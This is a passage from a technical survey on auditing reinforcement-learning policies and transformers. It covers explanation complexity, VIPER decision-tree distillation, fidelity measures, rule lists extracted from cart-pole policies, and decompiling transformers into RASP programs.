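| Can some set of at most k inputs settle it? | NP-complete | fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Can changing at most k inputs reverse it? | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| With some inputs unknown, how many completions give "yes"? | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Researchers believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems would stay hard even for a machine that could answer any NP-complete question instantly. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) explains why networks are harder to analyze than trees. The number of possible sets of inputs grows exponentially for both, but a program can quickly check whether a given set settles a tree's decision, while each check is also hard for a network.

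These worst-case results show that any method will probably be slow on some networks, but those may not be the networks people train. Barceló and colleagues don't claim that computational complexity is the right measure of interpretability.

They also concern how hard an explanation is to find, not how long it is. Any five inputs that are on explain a "yes" from the majority unit, even though the whole function takes 126 rules. For parity, the search is trivial because the explanation is always all n inputs, but that explanation is useless. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) finds that some questions about decisions are hard even when the model is itself a list or set of rules.

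Later work looked for easier versions of the problem. *Hard to Explain* (2024) argues that the difficulty depends on the distribution of inputs as well as the type of model. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, consider sets of inputs that preserve a model's answers with a given probability, averaged over a fixed dataset. Adding an input to the set never lowers this average, so a program can discard inputs one at a time until no more can be removed. This takes polynomial time even for neural networks. For a single decision, adding an input can lower the probability, and the corresponding problem is NP-hard.

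That helps an auditor with a log of past decisions, but the result holds only for the log. In Simas's digit classifier, for example, an input that looks unnecessary in the data can matter for cases outside it.

The newest results restrict the network instead. In a *neural additive model*, a separate small network processes each input, and the model adds up their outputs. Majority has this form. In such a model, the number of verification runs needed to find the smallest set of inputs that settles a decision is proportional to the number of inputs. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) prove in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* that this advantage disappears in the worst case if each small network can read several inputs, even with a fixed limit on how many. The problem is then Σ₂ᵖ-hard, as it is for networks in general.

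They found two ways around this. One is to require that the groups of inputs overlap very little. The other is a stricter test, in which an input outside the explanation can take different values in different groups at the same time. Such combinations can't occur, so explanations that pass the test sometimes include more inputs than necessary, but they are always valid.

Refaeli and colleagues tested both approaches on trained networks, using nine benchmarks. The explanations were much smaller than those from standard algorithms, which remove one input at a time and check the rest, and often took less time to compute. The networks were also more accurate than ordinary additive models. But these networks had a known, limited set of interactions by design, which an auditor can't assume of a finished policy that someone else built.

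## Decision trees trained to imitate a deep policy

An auditor can query a finished policy regardless of how its network was built. In reinforcement learning, the most common way to summarize the results is to train a decision tree to imitate the network. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, lists 17 such works up to 2024. The main example here is VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. They chose trees because they wanted policies that a computer could check, and trees are much easier to verify than networks.

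### Small errors lead to unfamiliar states

The obvious method, *behavior cloning*, is to record the states the network visits and the actions it takes, then fit a tree to them. Suppose the tree agrees with the network in 99% of those states, and an episode lasts 200 steps. The chance that they agree throughout the episode is 0.99²⁰⁰, about 13%. After one wrong turn, the warehouse robot may be in an aisle that the network never enters. The tree's training data contain nothing from that aisle, so the 99% no longer applies and one mistake can lead to many more.

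Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) addressed this with DAgger, an algorithm that lets the student act, then records what the expert would have done in the states the student reached. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) compared DAgger with behavior cloning while training about 40,000 small policies. Behavior cloning did worse on both simple control tasks and simulated robots.

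DAgger also gives an auditor some information about situations that a skilled policy avoids. But the student's mistakes determine which of these situations come up, and the situations that worry the auditor may not be among them.

### How VIPER weights its examples

VIPER adds the network's Q-values to DAgger. It works as follows:

1. Run the current tree for several episodes. In the first round, run the network itself.
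2. Label every state reached with the network's top-ranked action.
3. Add these examples to those from earlier rounds.
4. Draw a new training set from the examples, choosing each with a probability proportional to its weight.
5. Fit a decision tree to the new set.
6. Repeat, then keep the best tree from all the rounds.

The weight of a state $s$ is the gap between the best and the worst action:

$$w(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

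If the network outputs only action probabilities, VIPER uses their logarithms as Q-values.

Here are invented values for two states in Pong, the video game in which each player moves a paddle to return a ball.

| State | Up | Stay | Down | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ball is moving away | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| The ball is about to pass the paddle | 0.90 | −0.80 | −1.00 | 1.90 |

VIPER draws the second state 95 times as often as the first, so in the weighted data one error in a state like the second counts as much as 95 errors in states like the first. A small tree can therefore use its few splits on the states that decide the game.

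The weight depends on the worst action, which may not be the one the tree confuses with the best. If the values were 0.90, 0.89 and −1.00, the weight would still be 1.90, although choosing the second action instead of the first would lower the value by only 0.01.

Bastani and colleagues prove that one policy can agree with the expert more often than another and still earn less reward. In a version of their example with 33 time steps, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor. There is a prize of just over 32 at the right end and nothing at the left end, but a turn downwards near the left end leads to a prize of 33. The expert goes left and then down. A policy that always goes left agrees with the expert in every state it visits except one, but earns nothing. One that always goes right earns almost the full prize, even though it disagrees with the expert in every state except the last. The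 second policy scores better on VIPER's measure of error, but an auditor who wants to know what the expert does would learn far more from the first.

The VIPER paper also proves that, with this measure, the imitator's loss of reward grows at most in proportion to the length of an episode, provided the imitator is accurate in the critical states. DAgger's guarantee allows the loss to grow with the square of the length. Fitting a decision tree does not meet the mathematical conditions for either guarantee, so VIPER itself is a heuristic.

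### The trees and the proofs

Most of the trees matched the scores of their networks.

| Task | Network's reward | Tree's reward | Tree size (nodes) | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 21 | 21 | 769 | How far the inputs can change before the action does, at five states |
| Toy Pong | 250 | 250 | 31 | The agent never misses the ball, after a repair |
| Cart-pole, moving right | 200 | 200 | 3 | The pole stays up for ten steps |
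| Cart-pole, standing still | – | 200 | 3 | The system returns to balance after a small disturbance |
| Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot | 4,189 | 4,014 | 9,757 | No proof |

Without the weighting, DAgger needed a tree of 7,967 nodes for a perfect score in Atari Pong, about ten times as many as VIPER needed with it.

In cart-pole, the agent balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. A tree with three nodes tests one condition and has two possible outputs. The proof that the pole stays up took 1.5 seconds, but it covers only ten of the 200 steps and uses a linear approximation of the physics.

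Toy Pong has a wall in place of the opponent. A solver found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can oscillate and miss it. Bastani and colleagues tried two fixes: adding a question at the top of the tree and making the paddle slightly longer. With either fix, the solver proved in under five seconds that the agent never loses.

### Why the proofs do not transfer to the network

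The network did not have this fault, so an auditor who took the tree for a description of the network would have wrongly attributed the fault to it. An auditor could also prove the tree safe and miss a failure in the network. Bastani and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the toy Pong network has other faults.

The stability proof for cart-pole has even less to do with the original network. Neither that network nor its tree was stable, so the proof is for another tree, trained to imitate a controller that works from the equations of motion. In Atari Pong, verifying the tree took under 2.9 seconds per state. For a separately trained network, a tool called Reluplex took 12 to 649 seconds on four states and timed out after an hour on the fifth. This is good evidence that trees are easier to check, but it doesn't show that the Pong tree and the network it imitates are equally robust. For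 that, an auditor needs proofs about the network itself, like Thrun's.

As with the move counts in CLARION's maze, equal reward doesn't show that a tree and its network choose the same actions. Any policy that keeps the pole up for 200 steps gets a reward of 200, and Bastani and colleagues don't report how often any of their trees agrees with its network.

The weighting makes the problem worse. If the Pong network jerks its paddle down whenever the ball moves away, the habit barely lowers its score, so a small tree will probably omit it. That hardly matters in a game, but on a real machine it could wear out a motor. The Q-values measure only the reward that the designers chose, so VIPER gives little weight to anything they forgot to penalize. The Q-values are also the network's own estimates, so if the network wrongly rates a dangerous action as harmless, that state gets a low weight too.

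An auditor could remove the weights and aim for plain agreement, but would then have to accept a larger tree.

### A shortcut that a tree revealed

Six years later, a VIPER tree did help to expose a previously unknown shortcut in Pong networks. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained small networks on named objects and the distances between them, then extracted trees. The Pong tree based its moves on the vertical distance between the two paddles and made little use of the ball. An agent can play well this way because the game's built-in opponent follows the ball so closely that their vertical positions are more than 99% correlated.

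Delfosse and colleagues tested the agents by making the opponent invisible while it continued to play. Both the tree agents and ordinary networks trained on screen images dropped to the level of random play. Maps of which parts of the screen mattered to the image networks had looked sensible, highlighting the ball and both paddles. When the researchers removed the opponent from the inputs and retrained the agent, it learned to play whether or not the opponent was visible.

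The 2018 Pong tree could not have revealed this shortcut, because its inputs described only the ball and the agent's own paddle. The tree imitated a deep Q-network trained on images, and Delfosse and colleagues found similar drops in other networks of that type. The 2018 network may well have followed the opponent while its tree followed the ball, and both scored 21.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) tests similar changes to other Atari games, most of which should make the games easier. In a game about crossing a road, for example, one change stops the cars from moving. People's scores rose clearly in 13 of 15 games, while even the most robust type of image network lost more than half its score in 10. Agents based on decision trees held up better but also lost points in many games, so a readable policy still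 needs testing outside its training conditions.

### Using the tree in place of the network

One reply to these objections is to deploy the tree and discard the network. Every proof about the tree then applies to the policy in use, and the tree's disagreements with the network no longer matter. This seems practical when the tree gets nearly as much reward as the network, the sensors supply the quantities the tree tests, and the tree is small enough to check. If a camera is the only sensor, another network has to detect the objects first, and the auditor still has to examine that network.

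Heating is a plausible application. *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) tests trees with 3 to 31 decisions on two weeks of data. Trees that grew unevenly, with more decisions where they helped, came closer to the network's reward than full trees of the same size.

On some other tasks, replacing the network with a tree greatly reduces the reward. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) compares networks with trees limited to a size of 1,024. On a swimming robot, both scored 355. On the half-cheetah, the reward fell from 8,898 to 5,023, and on a walking robot from 3,917 to 1,815. That half-cheetah network scored much higher than the 2018 one, so the tree had a higher score to match. In a lunar landing game, the tree scored 233 and its network 149, so the tree is a good replacement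 for the network but probably doesn't describe its policy well.

A tree that imitates a deep policy can also be hard to read. Anyone can trace a single decision through a deep tree, but *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that people can't do the computations of a deep VIPER tree themselves. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER doesn't find the best trade-off between size and performance, so some of its trees are larger than they need to be.

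In the large comparison by Kohler and colleagues, small policies, including trees, linear formulas and tiny networks, could replace the original networks on some fairly complex tasks. Some solved a version of Pong with 20 input numbers and the half-cheetah with 17, although the half-cheetah's passing score was only 3,000. None solved Seaquest, an Atari game with 180 inputs. On average, the small policies scored lower than the original networks on both the robot tasks and the Atari games.

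### Recent measurements of fidelity

Many of these comparisons measure only reward. Researchers who also record agreement may not use it to choose a tree. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) monitors agreement but judges its tree mainly by whether it keeps its balance for 1,000 steps in each of 50 episodes.

On Atari games, fidelity can be a poor guide to reward. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) reports that a summary of a Ms. Pac-Man network scored badly despite 82.9% fidelity. A tree for Road Runner outscored its network with only 54.7% fidelity.

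In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) distill decision trees from policies that play from screen images. A network first compresses each image into 16 numbers, and the tree splits on those. This makes the task manageable, but a split on "feature 12" means little to an auditor who doesn't know what that feature responds to. They also train the tree on states that the original policy visits, without DAgger's correction. One of their Ms. Pac-Man networks took the same action throughout the recorded episodes, so a single rule would have perfect fidelity on them. That rule would be a useful audit finding, but a high fidelity score alone would not reveal it.

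*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) is the most detailed recent attempt to connect proofs about a tree to the network it imitates. Farooq and Iqbal trained five simulated drones to find targets on a 20 × 20 grid while exchanging messages. Each drone's tree has about 1,800 decision nodes and 97.9% fidelity. Fidelity was only 78.2% when the trees used the drones' raw observations, and the increase came from features the researchers designed, such as the distance to the nearest target.

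They calculated a collision probability of 0.3% for the trees, using an estimated model of how neighboring drones behave. In the worst case, each disagreement between a tree and its network could cause a collision. At a disagreement rate of 2.1% over 200 steps, the bound for the networks is

$$0.003 + 200 \times 0.021 \approx 4.2$$

A probability can't exceed 1, so this bound is useless, as Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge. They therefore ran the networks for 10,000 episodes and found a collision rate of 0.2%. The gap between the trees and the networks was larger for finding all the targets in time, with the trees succeeding in 43.8% of episodes and the networks in 48.2%. The assurance about the networks comes from these runs, which didn't require the trees. The trees give auditors something to read, and Farooq and Iqbal suggest extracting branches of 8 to 15 nodes that lead to likely collisions.

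Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, obtained a useful bound on lost reward in a smaller task, which has two rooms, a key, a door and 16,944 reachable states. Garrido-Merchán queried the network in every reachable state, wrote its policy as an ordered list of rules in Prolog, a logic programming language, and calculated exactly how often the rules and the network disagree. The usual worst-case bound was again useless. A better bound, which adds up how much the network's choice is worth in only the states where the two disagree, was typically about 13,700 times tighter and was informative in all 15 runs. Because this bound covers only lost reward, the rules can satisfy it and still miss any number of the network's harmless habits.

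The method then edits the rules and keeps the changes that raise the reward. The edited program reached the best possible reward in every run. When Garrido-Merchán limited the network's training, the program beat the network in all 15 runs. An auditor needs the unedited version, including its mistakes.

Rules about objects can also be much shorter and more general than rules about coordinates. On a similar task, nine Prolog rules learned on an 8 × 8 grid also worked on 6 × 6 and 16 × 16 grids, where trees that used absolute coordinates earned no reward. Cart-pole has no relations between objects to use, and the rules earned less reward than VIPER's trees in all 15 runs. Garrido-Merchán also proves that the number of rules can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. With ten levels per input, a slanted boundary in six dimensions takes on the order of 10⁵ rules.

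### One-line formulas for artificial animals

*Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation* (Wang, Bulitko and colleagues, November 2026) reports a faster way to find very short summaries of a policy. In the study, simulated animals eat grass on a grid. A network with 300 weights controls each animal, choosing among five actions based on 11 numbers that describe nearby grass, other animals, and the animal's own energy and age. The researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on 450,100 random formulas. Given 64 examples of an animal's inputs and actions, the transformer writes a formula that should reproduce those actions. In its faster setting, it took 0.63 seconds on average, and its formulas were more accurate than those from a 45-minute genetic search.

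For one animal, the transformer wrote:

$$\operatorname{argmax}(\text{grass left}, \text{grass up}, \text{grass right}, \text{age})$$

The animal moves left, up or right, whichever has the most grass, unless its age (on a scale from 0 to 1) exceeds all three grass values, in which case it moves down. This formula matched the network on 509 of 512 test inputs. It describes the network rather than the task, because nobody would recommend ignoring the grass below and moving down because of age.

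The test inputs, however, were random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Age is the largest of the four numbers in a quarter of such inputs, but it would rarely be the largest for a young animal surrounded by grass. The 99% therefore doesn't measure how often the formula matches what the animal does during its life. Behavior cloning has the opposite problem, because it uses only states that the policy visits.

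The example came from a preliminary experiment. For the main comparison, Wang and colleagues selected 243 animals from about 5.6 million, partly by requiring that at least 75% of each animal's choices gain the most energy available. Someone who had never examined an animal's network could therefore write the rule "do whatever gains the most energy", and it would match at least 75% of the choices that animal made in life.

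The researchers also let animals retrain their networks on these formulas and pass the formulas to other animals. In a small world where the only permitted formula was "go where there is most grass", the animals tended to live longer. But this formula was the summary for every network, so any benefit came from the researchers' knowledge of the task. The effect disappeared with the full range of formulas and a larger world.

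## Rule lists made from eight cart-pole policies

An auditor can also write a rule list by counting which action the policy takes in each kind of situation. Liu did this in September 2026, in the study that comes closest to the kind of audit CLARION suggests. The study has one author and covers only two small control tasks, but it describes what went wrong in unusual detail.

The main task is cart-pole, a balancing task VIPER also used. The pole starts upright, and the agent earns a point for each step that the pole stays up and the cart stays on the screen (*Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). Here an episode lasts at most 500 steps, so a perfect score is 500. The agent observes the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and rate of turn.

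Liu trained eight networks on each task, each from a different random seed and for 300 episodes. The training method, REINFORCE, makes an action more likely when a high total reward follows it. The networks output action probabilities, not Q-values. Four of the cart-pole policies reached 500, and the other four scored between 130 and 201.

Before training, Liu divided each measurement into four bins, with cut points chosen so that each held a quarter of the values from random play. Four measurements give 4⁴ = 256 cells. All eight policies share these bins, so their rules can be compared. When each policy had its own bins, the edges differed by up to 0.157 units, so the same label could cover different ranges for different policies.

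### One cell with forty visits

During training, a program counts how often the agent takes each action in each cell. An action becomes the rule for a cell if the agent took it there at least 8 times and it made up at least 70% of the agent's actions in that cell.

Suppose an agent visits a cell 40 times and pushes right on 30 of them. Liu calls this share, 0.75, the rule's *confidence*, so the list gains the rule "in this cell, push right". The reader can't tell from this rule why the agent pushed left the other ten times. The policy may have given pushing right a probability of 75% throughout the cell. In that case the finished policy will push right every time, because it always takes its top-ranked action. Or the policy may push left in one corner of the cell, where the rule is then always wrong. Or the agent may have made the ten left pushes early in training, before the network had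 learned the task.

This way of counting fixes a problem with RER, CLARION's rule learner, which ignores steps where the agent's action differs from the rule's. For the agent that moved forward 8 times and turned left 92 times, RER could keep the rule "move forward", whereas Liu's program would output "turn left" with a confidence of 0.92. The counting doesn't affect training, since the networks were identical with and without it.

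The rules never widen, however, and each one specifies a bin for all four measurements. The cart-pole lists have 100 to 145 rules each, so they are partial lookup tables, like CLARION's unrevised rules for the maze. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, 2025) also divides measurements into intervals, but its rules can leave out measurements that don't matter. One of its rules for a Pac-Man agent has a single condition: if there is a wall to the north, the agent avoids going north.

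### How well each list matches its own policy

In new episodes, a policy's own rules applied to an average of 47.7% of its steps. Where a rule applied, it matched the policy's action 88.7% of the time. Multiplying these averages suggests that an auditor using the list would predict the policy's action correctly on about 42% of steps, predict it incorrectly on about 5%, and have no rule for the rest.

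Liu predicted that a rule list would do better than always guessing the more common action, and marks this prediction as contradicted. That seems too harsh, because the figures behind the verdict compare two networks with each other and don't involve a rule list. Always guessing the more common action would be right about 51% of the time for those two networks. The 88.7% is an average over all eight policies and only covers steps with a rule, but it is far enough above 51% that the rules probably carry information about their own policies.

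Requiring more confidence doesn't solve the problem. In a pilot with two policies and a 90% confidence threshold, the rules applied to only 0.41% of one policy's steps and 6.98% of the other's.

### Similar rules but different actions

Liu compared each pair of lists by dividing the number of rules that appear on both by the number that appear on at least one. This measure, the *Jaccard overlap*, averaged 0.56 across the 28 pairs of cart-pole lists.

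Liu then compared the actions of one pair of policies, those from seeds 11 and 29. Their rule lists had an overlap of 0.58 and gave the same action in all 77 cells that both covered. But on 10,000 fresh states, half from each policy's own runs, the two policies chose the same action only 51.4% of the time, close to the 50% expected if both chose at random.

Liu concludes that rule overlap carries no information about whether policies act alike, but one pair of policies can't show that. A proper test would check whether, across many pairs, policies with more overlap choose the same action more often. This pair is also an odd choice, because policy 11 scored 500 and policy 29 only 131. Still, one pair is enough to show that an auditor can't rely on overlap instead of comparing actions.

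The disagreement is also far from random, as the counts for each half of the sample show.

| States from | Policy 11's actions | Policy 29's actions |
|---|---|---|
| Policy 11's runs | 2,472 left, 2,528 right | 5,000 right |
| Policy 29's runs | 4,994 left, 6 right | 2,604 left, 2,396 right |

Each policy pushes left and right about equally often in its own runs, but almost always pushes in one direction in states from the other's runs. In states from policy 11's runs, the other policy almost always pushes right, so the two agree when policy 11 pushes right, which is about half the time.

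A simplified example shows how two policies could behave like this and still have similar rules. Suppose policies A and B look only at the pole's tilt, with positive numbers for a tilt to the right. A pushes right when the tilt is above 1° and left otherwise, while B switches at −1°. Each keeps the pole close to its own switching point and pushes both ways about equally often. But B always pushes right in the states A usually visits, and A always pushes left in the states B usually visits, so the two agree about half the time.

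If the bins have cut points at −4°, 0° and 4°, and both policies visited every bin during training, their lists would look like this:

| Tilt | A's rule | B's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Below −4° | push left | push left |
| −4° to 0° | push left | none, because its actions are mixed |
| 0° to 4° | none, because its actions are mixed | push right |
| Above 4° | push right | push right |

Two of the four distinct rules are on both lists, so the overlap is 0.5. The lists never contradict each other. The shared rules describe large tilts, which the finished policies rarely reach. The disagreements occur near upright, where the policies spend most of their time. On tilts spread evenly from −12° to 12°, A and B would agree about 92% of the time.

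Liu offers two possible explanations, that the policies spend their time in different states and that the bins are coarse. Coarse bins can hide disagreement even when two policies visit the same states. If both policies push right in 75% of a cell but push left in different corners, they get the same rule but agree in only half of the cell.

High-scoring policies can also differ from each other in many ways. In *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, the number of queries an auditor needs to tell apart policies that earn nearly the same reward but behave differently can grow exponentially.

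### Choosing the bins

The shared rules may describe the task more than the policies. Any sensible cart-pole policy pushes right when the pole is clearly falling to the right, and an auditor could probably have written many of these rules without seeing a network. When two lists had a rule for the same cell, the actions matched 99.9% of the time on average. Liu attributes this agreement to the coarse bins.

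The second task, Acrobot, gives some support to this reading. The agent swings a two-part arm until its tip is high enough, and loses a point for each step, up to 500. It has three actions, and dividing each of its six measurements into four bins gives 4,096 cells. When they took their top-ranked actions, all eight policies scored −500, the worst possible score. Their rule lists had an average overlap of only 0.10, and where two lists had a rule for the same cell, the rules agreed 45% of the time. The policies hadn't solved the task, so they had no common solution for their rules to reflect. But Acrobot also differs from cart-pole in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of solving the task.

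Random play is probably a poor way to place the cut points when auditing skilled policies. Random pushes soon tip the pole over, so the bins have to cover many large tilts. A skilled policy keeps the pole nearly upright and may spend most of its time in a few cells. *Representation of Reinforcement Learning Policies in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2020) instead ran a trained policy 500 times on the Mountain Car task and made the bins narrower where the policy spent more time. To keep several lists comparable, an auditor could pool the states that all the policies visit and fit one set of bins to them.

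Liu didn't try any other number of bins. More bins would separate more situations but leave less evidence in each cell. One cart-pole training log has about 98,000 steps, an average of 381 per cell. Eight bins per measurement would make 4,096 cells with an average of 24 steps each, so many more cells would probably fall short of the minimum of 8.

Decision trees can set their own cut points instead of using fixed bins. In one tree from *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, built for a harder version of cart-pole, the cart counts as central when its position is between −0.897 and 0.912. Such limits can match the points where a policy's behavior changes, but two policies would usually get different limits, which makes their rules harder to compare.

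### Training actions and final actions

Liu built the original lists from actions the agents took during training, when they explored by sampling each action from the network's probabilities. But Liu judged the rules against policies that always take the top-ranked action.

Suppose a finished Acrobot network gives the three actions probabilities of 60%, 25% and 15% throughout a cell. The finished policy always takes the first action there, but in a log of random draws that action would appear only about 60% of the time, so the cell would get no rule. If the auditor instead labels each recorded state with the network's top-ranked action, that action's share is 100% and the cell gets a rule.

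Confidence computed from top-ranked actions measures only how consistent the finished policy is across the cell, while confidence computed from training actions also depends on how randomly the agent was acting.

The fault came to light when Liu merged the eight lists into one policy. This policy follows the most confident rule for its current cell, or uses the average of the eight networks' outputs if there is no rule. For comparison, another version picked at random among the matching rules. These are the Acrobot scores, where a score closer to zero is better:

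| Source of the rules | Most confident rule | Random matching rule |
|---|---|---|
| Actions taken during training | −443 | −187 |
| Finished policies' top-ranked actions | −142 | −234 |

When the rules came from actions taken during training, choosing by confidence did much worse than choosing at random. When Liu rebuilt the lists from the finished policies' choices in the same recorded states, choosing by confidence did better than choosing at random. The share of steps with a matching rule hardly changed (95.7% before and 95.4% after), so the gain came from the new labels.

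The rebuild removed both the random draws and the actions of earlier, less trained versions of the network, so we can't tell which did more harm. The rebuild also didn't help everywhere, as the merged policy's score on cart-pole fell slightly, from 206 to 191.

For an audit, though, the rules should come from the policy that will run. Bastani and colleagues do this in VIPER, which labels states with the finished network's actions. If the deployed policy chooses at random between similar actions, a rule can name more than one. *Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning* (2021) extracts such rules from 50 episodes of a finished policy. Its ten rules describing a Mario-playing agent earned low rewards when an agent followed them, so the paper added a second phase to refine them.

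The improved Acrobot score of −142 isn't evidence of fidelity either. All eight policies scored −500, so the merged rules score much higher than any policy they are supposed to describe. Liu judges the rebuilt lists by this score rather than by how often each list matches its own network.

### Rules that produce their own evidence

Liu originally hoped the rules could guide training. In a separate set of runs, the agent had to follow a rule whenever one applied, and the program updated the rules every 50 episodes. The table gives the cart-pole scores. For the last column, Liu switched the rules off after training and tested the network alone.

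| Seed | Trained without the constraint | Trained with it, rules on | Trained with it, rules off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 500 | 182 | 128 |
| 29 | 131 | 294 | 365 |
| 43 | 154 | 500 | 218 |
| 71 | 130 | 387 | 238 |
| 101 | 201 | 149 | 80 |
| 149 | 500 | 96 | 486 |
| 211 | 500 | 403 | 121 |
| 307 | 500 | 161 | 165 |
| Mean | 327 | 272 | 225 |

All four policies that had reached 500 did worse with the constraint, and three of them fell below 200. Three of the other four improved. The fourth, seed 149, scored 486 with the network alone, but its rules overrode so many good actions that the score dropped to 96.

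The average decline is weak evidence that the constraint lowers scores. The changes range from −404 to +346, so an average of −55 over eight runs could easily be chance. Policies that already scored 500 also could not improve. In the pilot with the 90% threshold, seed 11's score fell from 500 to 121 even though its rules applied to only 0.41% of test steps, so small disturbances may be enough to change how training turns out.

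The constraint had a much more consistent effect on the rules. In all eight runs, it increased coverage and reduced agreement between the rules and the network. On average, coverage rose from 47.7% to 76.1%, while agreement on covered steps fell from 88.7% to 67.6%. The share of all steps on which a rule agreed with the network therefore rose from about 42% to about 51%. An auditor who looked only at that share would miss the drop in agreement on covered steps and think the list had become more faithful.

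The cell with forty visits shows how a rule's confidence can rise without the rule becoming more accurate. After the agent has pushed right 30 times and left 10 times, the constraint forces it to push right on every later visit. After 85 more visits, the count is 115 to 10, and the rule's confidence has risen from 0.75 to 0.92. The constraint has then produced 68% of the evidence, which is also the average Liu measured for the final rules, with a range of 45% to 85%. In all eight runs, the program never withdrew a rule or changed its action.

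The network also learns nothing from forced steps. REINFORCE adjusts the weights to change the logarithm of the chosen action's probability. The constraint sets that probability to 1, so its logarithm is 0 whatever the weights are, and the step doesn't change them. Between 37% and 74% of training steps were forced. If the network wrongly gives pushing left the higher probability in part of the cell, forced steps there won't correct it.

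CLARION's rules also steer the agent, but less rigidly. In the maze, Sun and colleagues limited the rules' influence, so the agent still tried other actions. Q-learning can learn from actions the rules choose. Because RER rates a rule by its results, repeating an action improves the rule's rating only if the action keeps working. These differences may help explain why steering sped up learning in the maze.

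CLARION still partly has this problem, since a rule that works fairly well makes the agent less likely to discover a better action. But its outcome counts are safer than action counts when rules influence behavior. For an audit that only observes the agent, action counts are better because they include the steps on which the agent departs from the rule.

### Six properties instead of one score

Liu argues that "auditable" covers six separate properties, and that auditors should report a result for each one without averaging them. Here they are in plain words, with the cart-pole results:

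| Property | What the auditor checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trace integrity | The log records what actually ran | All 1.1 million replayed steps matched |
| Lossless coding | The compressed log expands to the exact original | Passed, though the file was 8.4% larger than with ordinary compression |
| Rule coverage | Rules apply to new steps | 47.7% of steps |
| Behavioral agreement | Two policies take the same action in fresh states | 51.4% for the one pair compared |
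| Composition quality | The merged rules perform well | A score of 206, against an average of 331 for the eight networks |
| Value-model reliability | Separate estimates of each action's value are usable | A policy based on them scored 9 out of 500 |

The first two results are strong, but they concern the log, so a company could pass both checks with a policy that nobody understands. Liu also tested the integrity check by changing one reward in a copy of a log, and the program rejected the copy.

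An auditor most needs to know how well a rule list agrees with its own network, but the six properties don't include this. "Behavioral agreement" compares two networks with each other. The 88.7% figure comes from the constrained-training experiment, where it served as a baseline. Measuring how well every list agrees with its network would take little extra work. An auditor could run each finished network in new episodes, compare its top-ranked actions with its rules, and report the steps that no rule covers separately.

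## Programs and rules recovered from transformers

A language model is also a policy, since it maps the text so far to probabilities for the next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. Most language models are *transformers*, and their inputs vary in length, so rules about a fixed set of sensors don't suit them. A useful rule must be able to refer to something like "the word that came after the last 'If'".

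Transformers move information between positions through *attention*. The network represents each token as a list of numbers, from which an *attention head* computes a query, a key and a value for each position. The head scores the current position and all earlier ones by comparing the current position's query with their keys. The same exponential formula that turns Q-values into probabilities turns these scores into weights that add up to 1. The head then outputs the average of the values, using these weights. After each attention layer, a small network called an MLP processes every position separately.

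### Rewriting a trained network as a program

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, work with small transformers, each trained on one task, such as sorting a list of numbers. They turn these networks into programs in a variant of RASP, a programming language whose instructions correspond to operations that a transformer can carry out:

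- *Select* scores pairs of positions, as queries and keys do.
- *Aggregate* averages a variable over positions, using those scores as attention does.
- An *element-wise operation* transforms the variables at a single position, as an MLP does.
- *Project* turns a variable into scores for the next token.

The method first translates the whole network into a program without discarding anything, giving each path that information can take its own variable. In the first layer, for example, a head can compare tokens with tokens, tokens with positions, positions with tokens, or positions with positions, so it becomes four select instructions. The variables are readable because they mostly hold tokens and positions instead of raw activations, but the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. For finding the most frequent symbol in a string, a one-layer network becomes a program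 of 56 lines, and a four-layer network becomes a program of 16,201,616 lines.

Huang and colleagues then shorten the program. They attach a gate to each part and train the gates to remove as many parts as possible while keeping the output close to the original network's. They then try to replace the remaining matrices and functions with standard ones from a library, such as "the key equals the query". For the task of finding the most frequent symbol, both programs shrink to three lines, which average the tokens in the string and output the one with the largest share. Because the programs can use averaging, three lines are enough for a string of any length, whereas a majority vote over nine inputs takes 126 plain if-then rules.

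Huang and colleagues use a strict measure of fidelity to check a program. An input counts as a match only if the program and the network make the same prediction at every position the network was trained to predict. They accept the shortest program that matches the network on at least 90% of inputs.

The program gives an auditor evidence of mechanistic faithfulness that a tree trained to imitate a network can't provide. The program's lines come from parts of the network, and the network gives nearly the same outputs when the gates on the other parts are closed.

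### A program that copies a list

One network learned to copy a list of numbers in which no number appears twice. It reads a list such as 14, 23, 6, 9, then a separator, and then has to write the list out again. In plain words, the recovered program does this:

1. At each position, attend to the position just before it.
2. Store the token found there as "previous".
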